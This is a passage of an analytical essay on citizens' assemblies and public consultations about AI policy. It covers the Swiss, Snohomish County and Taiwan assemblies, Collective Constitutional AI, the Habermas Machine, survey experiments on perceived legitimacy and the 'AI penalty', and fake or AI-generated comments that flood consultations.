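The host may also have influenced the result. The assembly met at EPFL, and an EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture and helped with the second day's hearings. One of the 20 proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as an example recipient. The members may well have come up with this themselves, since 57 per cent of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8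 out of 11, but they had just spent four days as its guests and were not the best judges of its influence. Hiding their names would not have reduced that influence.

The organisers promised to publicise the proposals and explore how politicians might use them. No authority had committed in advance to respond, although the OECD's principles call for such a commitment.

### Three weekends in Snohomish County

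The Snohomish County assembly had a firmer link to a government. In July 2025 the county council voted 3 to 1 to use an assembly to help write rules for the county's own use of AI. According to the HeraldNet editorial *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), the council was expected to state which proposals it would implement and why.

The organisers mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and drew a representative group from the replies. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* states that 40 residents started work on 2 May 2026, and New America also gives 40. But KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (2026) both give 29. One proposal failed with 79 per cent support, which fits 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40.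 If 11 people dropped out, the remaining group may have been less representative of the county than the original one.

The identity rules differed by stage. Members talked face to face, and the organisers promised meetings open to the public. Reporters who sat in on the small groups agreed not to name speakers, so that people could debate candidly. On the last day, members voted anonymously on their phones while a county councillor watched. A recommendation needed 80 per cent to pass, which meant 24 of the 29 members voting, so any six could block a proposal without having to explain why.

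The proposal that fell one vote short recommended that the county use AI as a tool for its employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job. If members had voted by show of hands, everyone in the room, including the councillor, would have seen who was against protecting county jobs, and very little pressure could have changed the result. The secret ballot protected opponents from that pressure, but it also means that county employees will never learn who opposed the proposal or why.

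Some members were willing to criticise the process under their own names. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that facilitators were "very dismissive" of environmental concerns. She and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to add them to the final report as an appendix. People who give interviews are probably bolder than the rest, so this shows that members could criticise the process openly, but not that all of them felt free to do so. FIDE North America, which specialises in such assemblies, was to evaluate the process, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. An anonymous question about what members had left unsaid would be useful in that evaluation.

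Unlike the groups in Taiwan, these groups mixed AI professionals with people who had never heard of a large language model. The novices influenced at least one of the experts. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, said he had come to help the county make the most of AI, and that talking with the others had made him think more about its social effects.

The 35 recommendations that passed include calls for the county to disclose when employees use AI to answer residents' emails, make sure that humans take all final decisions, and set up an oversight board. The report listed several dozen more, with between 50 and 80 per cent support, as having "broad support". Only the assembly has adopted these recommendations. Members presented them in July to the county council, which recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Jared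 Mead, one of the councillors who sponsored the assembly, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything.

| Assembly | People and time | What members knew of each other | How opinions became a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450, one afternoon | Faces and screen names | Individual questionnaires before and after |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40, four days | Everyone met in person | Groups drafted, the full assembly voted and edited |
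| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 at the start, three weekends | Everyone met in person | Anonymous vote with an 80% threshold |

### Principles for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults how a chatbot should behave. They described the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI*. A survey company recruited people to match the population by age, sex, income and region, and screened them for some familiarity with AI. Participants never met, but submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the online platform Polis.

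Moderators first removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or impossible to carry out. The software found two opinion groups, and the team kept the statements that had strong support in both. Staff merged similar ideas and rewrote them as instructions for comparing answers, so that "The AI should be..." became "Choose the response that is...". The researchers then trained a model by having an AI system judge which of two answers better fit these principles and rewarding that answer.

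One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither became a principle, because the two groups disagreed about them. It makes sense for a chatbot that has to serve everyone to leave out such disputes, but a government often has to settle them.

The public's list of principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias on a standard test. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it was using at the time. The company treated the project as research and had not promised to adopt the rest.

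Anonymity kept participants' status from influencing the votes, but it did not limit the discretion of the moderators and staff who selected and reworded the statements. Whoever applies the principles also has discretion. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that different judges applying the same AI constitution agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

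### A machine that drafts the compromise

The Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements, whereas Polis can only choose among those that people have already written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Most of the questions were about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age.

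About five people each write their opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the most promising drafts. The members read these, rank them themselves, and write criticisms of the winner. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members vote again. Members read only the text the models produce and never learn who holds which opinion.

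The voting rule compares the drafts two at a time. In a group of five, for example, two members might rank three drafts A, B, C, two might rank them C, B, A, and one might rank them B, A, C. Only one person ranks B first, so B would lose if only first choices counted. But three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins. The rule can select a compromise that hardly anyone ranks first.

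Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and group members' opinions moved closer together. Results were similar among about 200 people recruited to represent the British population. The machine's advantage was modest, and the human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. The revised statements also gave extra weight to the minority's written views, which a shy dissenter might never have voiced in a meeting.

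The members lose the chance to question each other. If a member writes that an AI tutor harmed her son, nobody can ask her what happened, and her experience may survive in the group statement only as a phrase about protecting children. The members' opinions also pass through a model that someone else has trained. A slight tendency toward cautious wording would shift every group's statement in the same direction, and members who never saw the original opinions would have trouble noticing.

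### Agreement on vague words

Both methods invite the suspicion that they reward statements too vague to disagree with. Dong and colleagues tested this on two large public discussions, including the Polis consultation on Uber in Taiwan. To measure how vague a statement is, they describe specific cases and have a varied set of raters judge whether the statement permits each one. If x is the average share of raters who think it does, the disagreement over that case is

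d = 4x(1 − x)

The value d is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they are evenly split. If 90 per cent of raters think a rule on classroom AI lets pupils use a chatbot for revision, d is 0.36. The statement's score is the average of d over all the cases.

More ambiguous statements did not win broader support, and they seemed to turn some strong agreement into weak agreement. This is reassuring, but language models simulated the raters, and the researchers had compared the simulated judgements with real people's in only one domain. The finding also covers only statements that participants wrote. A machine that drafts statements to win agreement might have more success with vague ones.

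### Plans for larger assemblies

Ireland may hold the next national assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee has recommended one, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, though it is only one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report. Ireland has used assemblies for contentious subjects before, including abortion ahead of the 2018 referendum.

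The Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition of research and campaign groups, wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published a white paper and recommendations for the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. If many communities use the toolkit, its default identity rule could matter more than the rule at any single assembly.

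The most ambitious plan is in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by the political scientist Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026). It proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to help slow the development of the most advanced AI. The paper compares the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag if they cooperate, but the stag escapes if any of them leaves to catch a hare. Each hunter would rather cooperate, provided the others do.

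Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each country, racing while the other slows down is worth 3, racing together is worth 2, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If p is the chance that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing down is the better choice for a country if the chance that its rival will also slow down is above two-thirds. Countries that start out more suspicious than that will race, even though both would prefer not to. Landemore and Tang argue that these countries need assurance, which takes verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but a rival government won't trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk limits. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents the whole world to be the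 witness.

The argument depends on what each country wants. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice for every value of p, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang believe that a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown, but a government that doubts the danger may disagree.

Deciding whether to name the members of a global witness would also be unusually hard. As on the UN's scientific panel, some members might need protection from their own governments. But if nobody knew who the members were, the US and Chinese governments could each suspect the other of having picked some of them. Verified anonymity might satisfy both governments if they could agree on a verifier.

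### Which questions to give an assembly

Assemblies are better suited to some questions about AI than to others. In Snohomish County, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred a limit of 5 per cent. For a system that makes 10,000 decisions a year, the first limit would allow up to 1,500 mistakes and the second up to 500. Expertise in computing cannot settle how many mistakes residents should accept in return for faster or cheaper services, and the people who will suffer the mistakes and pay the taxes have the best claim to decide.

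Forty people meeting over a few weekends can't determine whether a particular system exceeds the 15 per cent limit, or why it failed. If an auditor checks 100 decisions and finds 10 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 17 per cent, so the auditor can't yet rule out a breach. Someone has to work out how many more decisions to check and how to choose them. After an accident, investigators must also read logs and reproduce the fault, because a majority vote on why a system failed would be no evidence of the cause.

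Results from existing assemblies support this division of labour. In Taiwan, participants' scores on the knowledge quiz rose by only about half a question after they deliberated. CDDRL notes that people at Meta's forum understood AI better afterwards but still found the more technical aspects hard, such as why models produce false statements. Yet both groups could say which trade-offs they preferred.

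Values and technical facts are hard to separate, though. To measure the errors of an emergency-call system, an auditor has to decide whether sending an ambulance to a healthy person counts as much as failing to send one to a dying person, which is a value judgement. Whoever decides which questions are technical can also keep awkward subjects away from the public, much as Rhodes felt the facilitators had done with the environment. The oversight board that the Snohomish members proposed would partly address these problems. Technical experts, residents and county employees would together classify each system by risk and plan its audits, and the residents could ask why an auditor had counted one kind of mistake and ignored another.

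## What the public accepts: surveys on legitimacy

Only 29 residents voted on how Snohomish County should use AI, but any rules the council adopts will apply to everyone in the county. Whether the other residents are willing to accept those rules is a question of perceived legitimacy, which researchers have mostly studied with survey experiments. In these experiments, people who took no part in a decision read how others made it and then judge the process.

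### How the experiments work

Researchers write several versions of a description and randomly assign one to each respondent. Suppose 1,000 people read that a panel has recommended banning AI from job interviews. Half also read that the panel published its members' names, and the other half read that it kept them private. If 60 per cent of the first group would accept the ban and 50 per cent of the second, the sentence about names probably caused most of the difference, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

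In a conjoint experiment, respondents see two imaginary assemblies, each with many randomly chosen features, and pick the one they prefer. From thousands of these choices, researchers can calculate how much each feature matters. An effect of 4 percentage points means that respondents would choose an assembly with the feature over one without it about 54 times in 100, with everything else varying at random.

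People who accept a decision in a questionnaire may still ignore it or vote against the council that made it, and people who object may comply out of habit. People also seldom learn much about real processes. In Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger's *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (2024), between 40 and 50 per cent of respondents in the United States, Ireland and Finland had never heard of citizens' assemblies or similar bodies. Survey experiments describe the details of a process to respondents, so they may exaggerate how much those details matter outside the survey. But Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025) warn in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* that people may answer more or less at random when a case is fictional and has no consequences, which would hide real effects. Survey experiments are therefore better at showing which features people react to than at predicting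 how many will comply.

### Open meetings and reasons given afterwards

De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, distinguish between letting outsiders see a discussion and telling them only the decision and the reasons for it. A panel that doesn't want to reveal who said what can easily publish its decision and reasons while keeping the discussion closed, so it matters whether the public is satisfied with reasons alone.

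They and two colleagues tested this on upper secondary students, who each read one of five versions of an account of a conference at a school. At the conference, representatives of the students and teachers met the principal to decide on rules for mobile phones in classrooms and on students' right to complain formally about teachers.

| Meeting | What participants learned |
|---|---|
| Closed | The decisions only |
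| Closed | The decisions and, afterwards, the reasons |
| On a web camera | The reasons, and that students could watch |
| On a web camera | The reasons, with an extract in which members argued respectfully and were open to changing their minds |
| On a web camera | The reasons, with an extract in which members bargained and made threats |

Participants rated the closed meeting without reasons as the least fair. Once they had the reasons, knowing that the meeting was open to students made no detectable difference, and neither did seeing the members bargain. They rated the meeting with respectful argument as fairer than both closed meetings and the open meeting from which they saw no extract.

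*Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) concludes that decision-makers can gain a good deal of acceptance by carefully explaining afterwards the decisions they made in private. This is encouraging for an AI policy panel that wants to publish a detailed report without attributing remarks to its members. But the study's participants knew whom each side at the school conference represented, and they might be less accepting of a panel of strangers who represent nobody in particular.

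Secrecy can also reduce support for a policy. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a German survey experiment, found that people supported a policy less when the negotiations had not been transparent. The experiment was prompted by arguments over the secrecy of European trade talks with the United States and Canada.

Telling people how a decision was made can lower their trust when the decision involves a painful choice. De Fine Licht and Naurin describe another experiment, in which ordinary citizens read that health authorities would stop funding fertility treatment and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. Some also learned whether doctors or politicians had made the choice, and whether the decision-makers had first consulted a citizens' panel. The control group, which learned only what the decision was, trusted the health care system most, even more than people who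 read a favourable account of a process that had involved citizens.

De Fine Licht and Naurin explain this with the idea of a taboo trade-off, a choice between things that people feel nobody should weigh against each other, such as money and life. People may know that such choices are necessary and still resent seeing someone make them. AI policy involves similar choices. For example, an assembly might lose trust if it published its debate about how many missed emergencies to accept in return for a cheaper ambulance service.

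People also judge openness largely by what others tell them about it. *Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,099 participants in which those who thought a process was transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But outside sources' statements about the process's openness shaped this impression more than its actual openness did, and actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance. So if a newspaper describes an AI panel as secretive, publishing hundreds of pages of transcripts might not undo the damage.

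### Which assemblies outsiders prefer

*Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?* (Goldberg and Bächtiger, 2022) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,039 people in Germany. Respondents first watched a short video about citizen forums and read arguments for and against various designs. They then chose one forum from each of six pairs of imaginary forums that differed in nine features. Goldberg, Bächtiger and Lindell later ran a very similar experiment with 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland.

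| Feature | Germany | United States, Ireland and Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Forum makes binding decisions instead of advising officials | −2.5 points | −4.1 points |
| Politicians sit alongside citizens | Preferred | +5.7 points |
| Random selection instead of volunteers | Preferred | Preferred |
| Large group instead of a small one | Preferred | Preferred |
| Clear majority instead of a narrow one | Preferred | Preferred |
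| Conclusion matches the respondent's own view | +6.5 points | Preferred |

The results were similar in four countries, so they are less likely to reflect one country's politics, but the effects are modest. In Germany, respondents would choose a forum whose conclusion they liked over one whose conclusion they disliked only about 56 times in 100. This and the preference for groups of about 500 over groups of about 20 were the two largest effects. The Swiss and Snohomish assemblies, which began with 40 members each, were rather small by respondents' standards, but Snohomish's 80 per cent threshold more than met their wish for a clear majority.

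Organisers can satisfy most of these preferences without naming any members, by publishing the size of the group, the method of selection and the vote totals. Outsiders may also want to know what kinds of people took part. *How minipublics can help democracy*, an article in The Loop, describes research on a panel in Northern Ireland on whether to stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. People cared most that the panel included members who shared their political and national allegiance, the characteristic most relevant to the question. For a panel on AI at work, that characteristic might be occupation, so it would be useful to publish how many members were drivers, nurses or programmers.

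The preference for an advisory role fits an objection by the philosopher Cristina Lafont. She argues that people outside an assembly can't know whether its members share their interests and values, and that even members who start out with opinions similar to theirs may change their minds during discussion. If the assembly's decisions were binding, everyone else would have to defer to it blindly. Defenders of assemblies reply that lay members may deserve more trust than politicians because they don't have to please a party or win re-election. Respondents in the United States, Ireland and Finland trusted ordinary citizens as decision-makers more than politicians or political institutions, but even those who trusted citizens most did not really favour binding assemblies.

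Publishing the members' names would hardly answer Lafont's objection, because a stranger's name reveals little about that person's values. Outsiders would learn more from a summary of how many members changed their minds and why.

An assembly that only advises can cause resentment too. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite evidence that people who have a say but little influence sometimes react worse than people who have no say. Goldberg and colleagues cite a Belgian experiment in which people thought a process was more legitimate when politicians adopted an assembly's recommendations. Many people seem to want politicians to keep the final decision but listen to the assembly.

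### A real jury and a missing experiment

Himmelroos and colleagues asked 2,992 people about a real citizens' jury rather than a fictional one. In April 2021, the jury's 33 Finnish members spent three days assessing the government's climate plans. Each respondent read one of 16 accurate descriptions, which varied in whether they mentioned that university researchers had organised the jury, that its members reflected the population and that they had questioned experts. Half also included one of the jury's recommendations and the reasons for it.

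Average trust was about 5.6 out of 10 among respondents who read the recommendation and 5.2 among the others. The facts about the process made no detectable difference to overall trust. However, respondents who learned how the jury was selected were more likely to believe that it represented diverse views and would influence politicians.

This supports the finding that reasons matter, but the recommendation was easy to like because it favoured making climate-friendly food cheaper without raising the price of other food. The researchers chose it because the jury had agreed with the ministry on this point but had criticised some of the ministry's other plans. Respondents may have trusted the jury more because they liked its conclusion, as the German results would suggest.

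None of these experiments varied whether the public could learn members' names. The school experiment varied whether outsiders could watch a discussion, but the conjoint experiments on citizens' assemblies did not. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether the public would reject or prefer an assembly with anonymous members.

Researchers could fill this gap fairly cheaply by adding a tenth feature to the German design. Some imaginary forums would publish their members' names, and others only their occupations and ages. With as many respondents and choices as before, the survey could reliably detect an effect of about 2 percentage points. It would also be much easier to run than a trial on real experts, because nobody would have to consent to being named. However, it would measure only how outsiders react to names, not how names affect what members say.

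### The AI penalty

Organisers who move a consultation online often change several things at once. Participants type or click instead of talking in a room, they can't see who wrote what, and AI may moderate or summarise the discussion. The Habermas Machine, for example, combines all three. If fewer people want to take part, or fewer accept the result, the reason may be the switch to typing or the use of AI rather than the hidden names.

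In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how the use of AI affects people's views of online discussions. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 German adults about tasks such as selecting participants, checking facts and summarising arguments. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, chosen at random from twelve. Three were assigned to AI and three to human moderators or translators. The descriptions were otherwise almost identical, to isolate the effect of AI. After each one, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and said whether they expected the process to be fair, include diverse views and lead to good solutions.

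| Share of ratings above the middle of the scale | Humans do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the "AI penalty". They also asked 761 people why they had shown no interest in at least one discussion run with AI. Of these, 45 per cent cited distrust or fear of AI, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans.

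On average, AI reduced interest in taking part by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. The reduction varied with people's opinions about AI, but not with their opinions about technology in general. The study's estimates imply a reduction of about 0.47 points for someone whose worry about AI is one standard deviation above average, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below.

This is a particular problem for consultations about AI. If AI moderates the discussion, the people most worried about AI will be more likely to stay away, and the results may make the public look more enthusiastic than it is. Matching participants to the population by age, sex and region would not correct this. Organisers could ask people about their attitudes to AI before telling them that AI will moderate, and check whether the worried ones drop out.

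Respondents in this study read about AI but did not see it used. People in the Habermas Machine trials slightly preferred its statements to human ones, but they had already agreed to take part. Both results may be right, because AI may put some people off joining, while those who do join may like what it produces.

An experiment on anonymity would therefore need to keep the moderator the same, or vary names and moderators separately. Researchers would need four versions to test two identity rules with two kinds of moderator. They could then see whether people object to anonymity itself or to the software that often comes with it. They may also need to treat online discussion separately, since Germans who thought the political system ignored them were less keen than others on online forums.

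### Accepting a loss

The harder test of a process is whether the losing side accepts the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI and Collective Decisions* whether hearing from other participants would increase this consent.

The study's 181 participants, all living in the United States, voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers. Before the vote, an AI system interviewed about half of them aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a map of other people's likely positions, which a language model had predicted from those people's interviews. Each person on the map appeared as an avatar with a pseudonym. Participants could click on an avatar to read about that person's experiences and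 hear excerpts in the person's own voice.

Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. Among those who had not given an interview, people who saw the map trusted the decision 0.71 standard deviations more and better understood how the group had reached it. They were more willing to comply by only 0.34 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 6 per cent of the time.

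The map raised trust much less among people who had given interviews, by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so took the loss harder. Asking residents for long personal testimony may therefore not make defeat easier for them to accept.

Participants who lost the vote in this experiment came to trust the decision more without learning anyone's real name. But the comparison group saw no votes, reasons or voices, so the experiment can't show whether real names would have raised trust more or less than pseudonyms. In follow-up interviews, one participant who had not seen the map wanted to know the other voters' occupation, education, age and gender, but did not ask for their names. Some who had neither seen the map nor given an interview wondered whether the other participants were real people. Verified anonymity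 could resolve that doubt if participants trusted whoever did the checking.

The pseudonyms also gave speakers only limited anonymity, because a colleague or relative could recognise a voice at once, especially beside a summary of the speaker's life. That risk may be acceptable in a study of paid volunteers who agreed to share their recordings, but not for an AI company employee describing a safety problem.

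### When acceptance is a poor guide

Fulay and colleagues fixed every result in advance so that all participants would lose, and chose which profiles to display so that the map matched the result. One participant correctly suspected that the vote percentages weren't real, but hearing their own recording reassured them about the profiles. This was a reasonable way to study people who lose a vote, but a government could use the same kind of map, with genuine voices, to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

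Mill argued that people with power over others owe them an account of how they use it. If he is right, they owe it even to those who would be content without one. In the health care experiment, trust was highest among those who knew least about how the authorities had made the decision. But a careless or corrupt authority could benefit from patients' ignorance as much as a careful one, so this finding doesn't justify keeping patients uninformed.

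Openness may also reduce trust for good reasons. De Fine Licht and Naurin describe cross-country research which found that greater transparency went with lower trust in institutions in more corrupt countries. They point out that a loss of perceived legitimacy can be valuable when it results from exposing wrongdoing. If published minutes showed that an AI panel had copied its advice from a company's submission, the public would be right to trust it less.

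People may also reject a process that deserves their support. Someone who wants police to use facial recognition may call an assembly biased only because it recommended a ban. Reluctance to join an AI-moderated discussion is harder to judge, because it may come from a general dislike of AI or from a reasonable fear that the software will leave out unusual opinions. Surveys can count the people who refuse, but finding out whether the software does leave out unusual opinions requires testing it.

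Organisers should therefore not use a survey to decide whether members must declare their financial interests or whether a minister must answer their recommendations. Surveys are more useful for choosing between arrangements that already meet these requirements. Suppose an assembly could publish either its members' names or a detailed description of who they are, and members would speak equally freely either way. If a survey showed that people on the losing side were more willing to accept the result when they knew the names, that would be a good reason to publish them.

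## Manipulation, pressure and the limits of anonymity

In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, some people who lost the vote wondered whether the other participants were real. Readers of any public consultation have reason to wonder too. The identity rule affects which kinds of manipulation are easiest. Fake participants can get in when nobody checks identities, even if every comment is signed. Real participants are easiest to pressure when outsiders know who they are. Organisers can manipulate the process most easily when nobody else can see individual answers. Language models add another problem because they can sometimes work out who wrote an unsigned text.

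### A name is not a check

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, or about 50 cents per comment. Roughly 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, and investigators never identified who sent the other 1.6 million. Fakes outnumbered genuine comments by about four to one, so an official who counted comments would have learned almost nothing about what the public wanted.

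The comments were not anonymous, because the firms working for the industry campaign attached real people's names and addresses to them. According to BuzzFeed News's *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, one advertising company claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to have comments submitted for them, when none had. It had copied about 1.4 million names from stolen records posted online, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three other firms paid $4.4 million in a settlement.

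The FCC repealed the rules, though it might well have done so anyway. Internal documents show that the campaign was meant to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a decision he already favoured.

An unsigned questionnaire sent to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses, with one reply allowed from each, would have been much harder to flood than the FCC's process, which accepted whatever arrived.

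### Letters from residents who didn't write them

Companies now sell campaign software that uses AI to vary the wording of mass letters so that they don't look like copies of one form. The best-documented case concerns a plan to charge fees on gas heaters in Southern California. The regional air-quality agency usually gets a handful of comments on an item. Before a vote in June 2025, more than 20,000 messages against the plan arrived through a platform called CiviClick, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. Staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the messages.

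The evidence does not fully support that headline. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick denies sending any message without consent. The agency's board rejected the plan by 7 to 5, but almost 40 local governments had also opposed it, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court. The check was also far too small to give a useful estimate of how many messages were forged. If three out of five people who reply disown their messages, the true share of forgeries could be from about 15 to 95 per cent, even if the people who replied were typical. With 60 denials out of 100 replies, the range would have been about 50 to 70 per cent, and the board could have had that estimate before it voted.

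A similar campaign followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a software company sent the regional air regulator at least 85 letters about a rule on gas water heaters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid for the letters. Chevron gave the group about $150,000 in the same three months, but the group didn't say what the money was for. The Sierra Club, which supports such rules and wants an investigation, cites a newspaper's finding that at least ten emails went out in people's names without their consent (*California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026).

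Whether the named person consented to a comment matters more here than who or what wrote it. A resident who asks a chatbot to write to the regulator is still expressing an opinion. A letter sent in a neighbour's name without their consent is a forgery, even if someone wrote it by hand.

Washington State's legislature received tens of thousands of comments against a tax on millionaires through its official website in February 2026. *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the supposed opponents included dozens of leaders of unions that backed the tax, and a state senator, listed twice, who said someone had used her name without permission. Legislators noticed these names because they knew the people, but a member of the public whose name was misused in the same way would probably never find out.

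Identifying fake comments doesn't guarantee that officials will ignore them. When a developer applied to build a large solar farm in Ohio, its vice president checked the public comments and found at least 34 with apparently false names or addresses, as well as dozens of anonymous ones (WYSU, 2026). Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the state board still refused the permit. The developer had an obvious interest in finding fakes, and there is no evidence that AI wrote them. None of these consultations was about AI policy, but a government that invites comments on an AI bill through the same kind of website will face the same problem.

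### Surveys answered by software

Survey companies usually know something about their respondents, but the researchers who buy the answers often see only a row of data. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an AI system could fill in such surveys without detection. The system, which 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* calls an "autonomous synthetic respondent", got past nearly all the checks that researchers use to catch bots.

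This shows what a cheat could do, but not how common cheating is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of real responses from 13 survey companies. Text that a human probably hadn't written appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies, but in about 16 per cent of 400 responses from the other. That one company supplied roughly 64 suspicious responses, more than the other 12 combined.

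Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. It sells access to survey respondents, so it has a commercial interest in finding that most of them are real people. A Prolific employee also co-wrote the reply by Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who accept that AI poses problems for surveys but argue that Westwood overstates them. The finding about the one bad supplier is still useful because it suggests that organisers can avoid much of the problem by choosing suppliers carefully.

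Suppose half the public supports a ban on AI in job interviews, and every fake respondent opposes it. If 1 per cent of responses are fake, measured support falls to 49.5 per cent, which hardly matters. If 16 per cent are fake, it falls to 42 per cent, and a newspaper can report that the public opposes the ban. The survey company Verasight, in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), points out that AI systems answer questions differently from people, so someone who uses one only to collect the fee will also bias the result, without meaning to sway it.

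Many fake respondents are human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports research by Litman, who found people in other countries filling in surveys for money in a language they barely understood. Some were buying and selling worker IDs that Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks had issued to other people. A test that only checks whether a respondent is human would let all of them through.

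Fake participants can also influence real ones in online deliberation. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* about large numbers of AI personas acting together. The warning is about what such groups could do, and nobody has yet caught one in a consultation on AI. Their proposed remedies, listed in idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), include looking for coordination that would be very unlikely by chance. On Polis, that might mean looking for accounts that vote identically on 50 statements. But trade union members who have all read the same leaflet may also vote identically, and removing them would itself be a form of manipulation.

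The scoring on Polis makes it harder for one big group to win by numbers alone, but a fake account has more effect in a small group than in a large one. If 12 of the 40 people in a group agree with a statement, ten fake supporters raise its support there from 30 to 44 per cent. In a group of 400 that also starts at 30 per cent, they raise it to less than 32 per cent. Checking that accounts are real is therefore most important when one side of a debate has few participants.

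### Pressure on people who take part

The OECD recommends keeping assembly members' names private during the process to prevent harassment, bribery and lobbying. These fears are sensible, but few cases are documented. Published accounts of the AI assemblies in Taiwan, Switzerland and Snohomish County mention no bribes or threats. The members served for a few weekends at most and only gave advice, so there may have been little reason to target them. Or perhaps nobody asked them whether they had been bribed or threatened. An assembly with the power to ban a product would be a much more attractive target.

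Better evidence comes from people who serve for longer or have more to lose. Some conference reviewers told Rastogi and colleagues about misconduct that depended on seeing each other's names. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed said their former colleagues were afraid to speak, though the company denies dismissing the three for being outspoken.

In the weeks before their vote, members of Southern California's air-quality board received thousands of emails and a federal prosecutor's warning of a lawsuit. They could not be anonymous, because some were elected officials and all were making a binding decision. But with better checks on the emails, they would have known how many came from actual residents.

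Organisers can hide who the members are, how they vote, or both, depending on the threat. Someone who wants to harass members has to find them, so keeping the membership list private helps. Someone who wants to buy votes also has to check how members voted, so a secret ballot helps even if the members are publicly known. In Snohomish County, meetings were open to the public and the final vote was secret, so members had the protection of a secret ballot but little protection from harassment.

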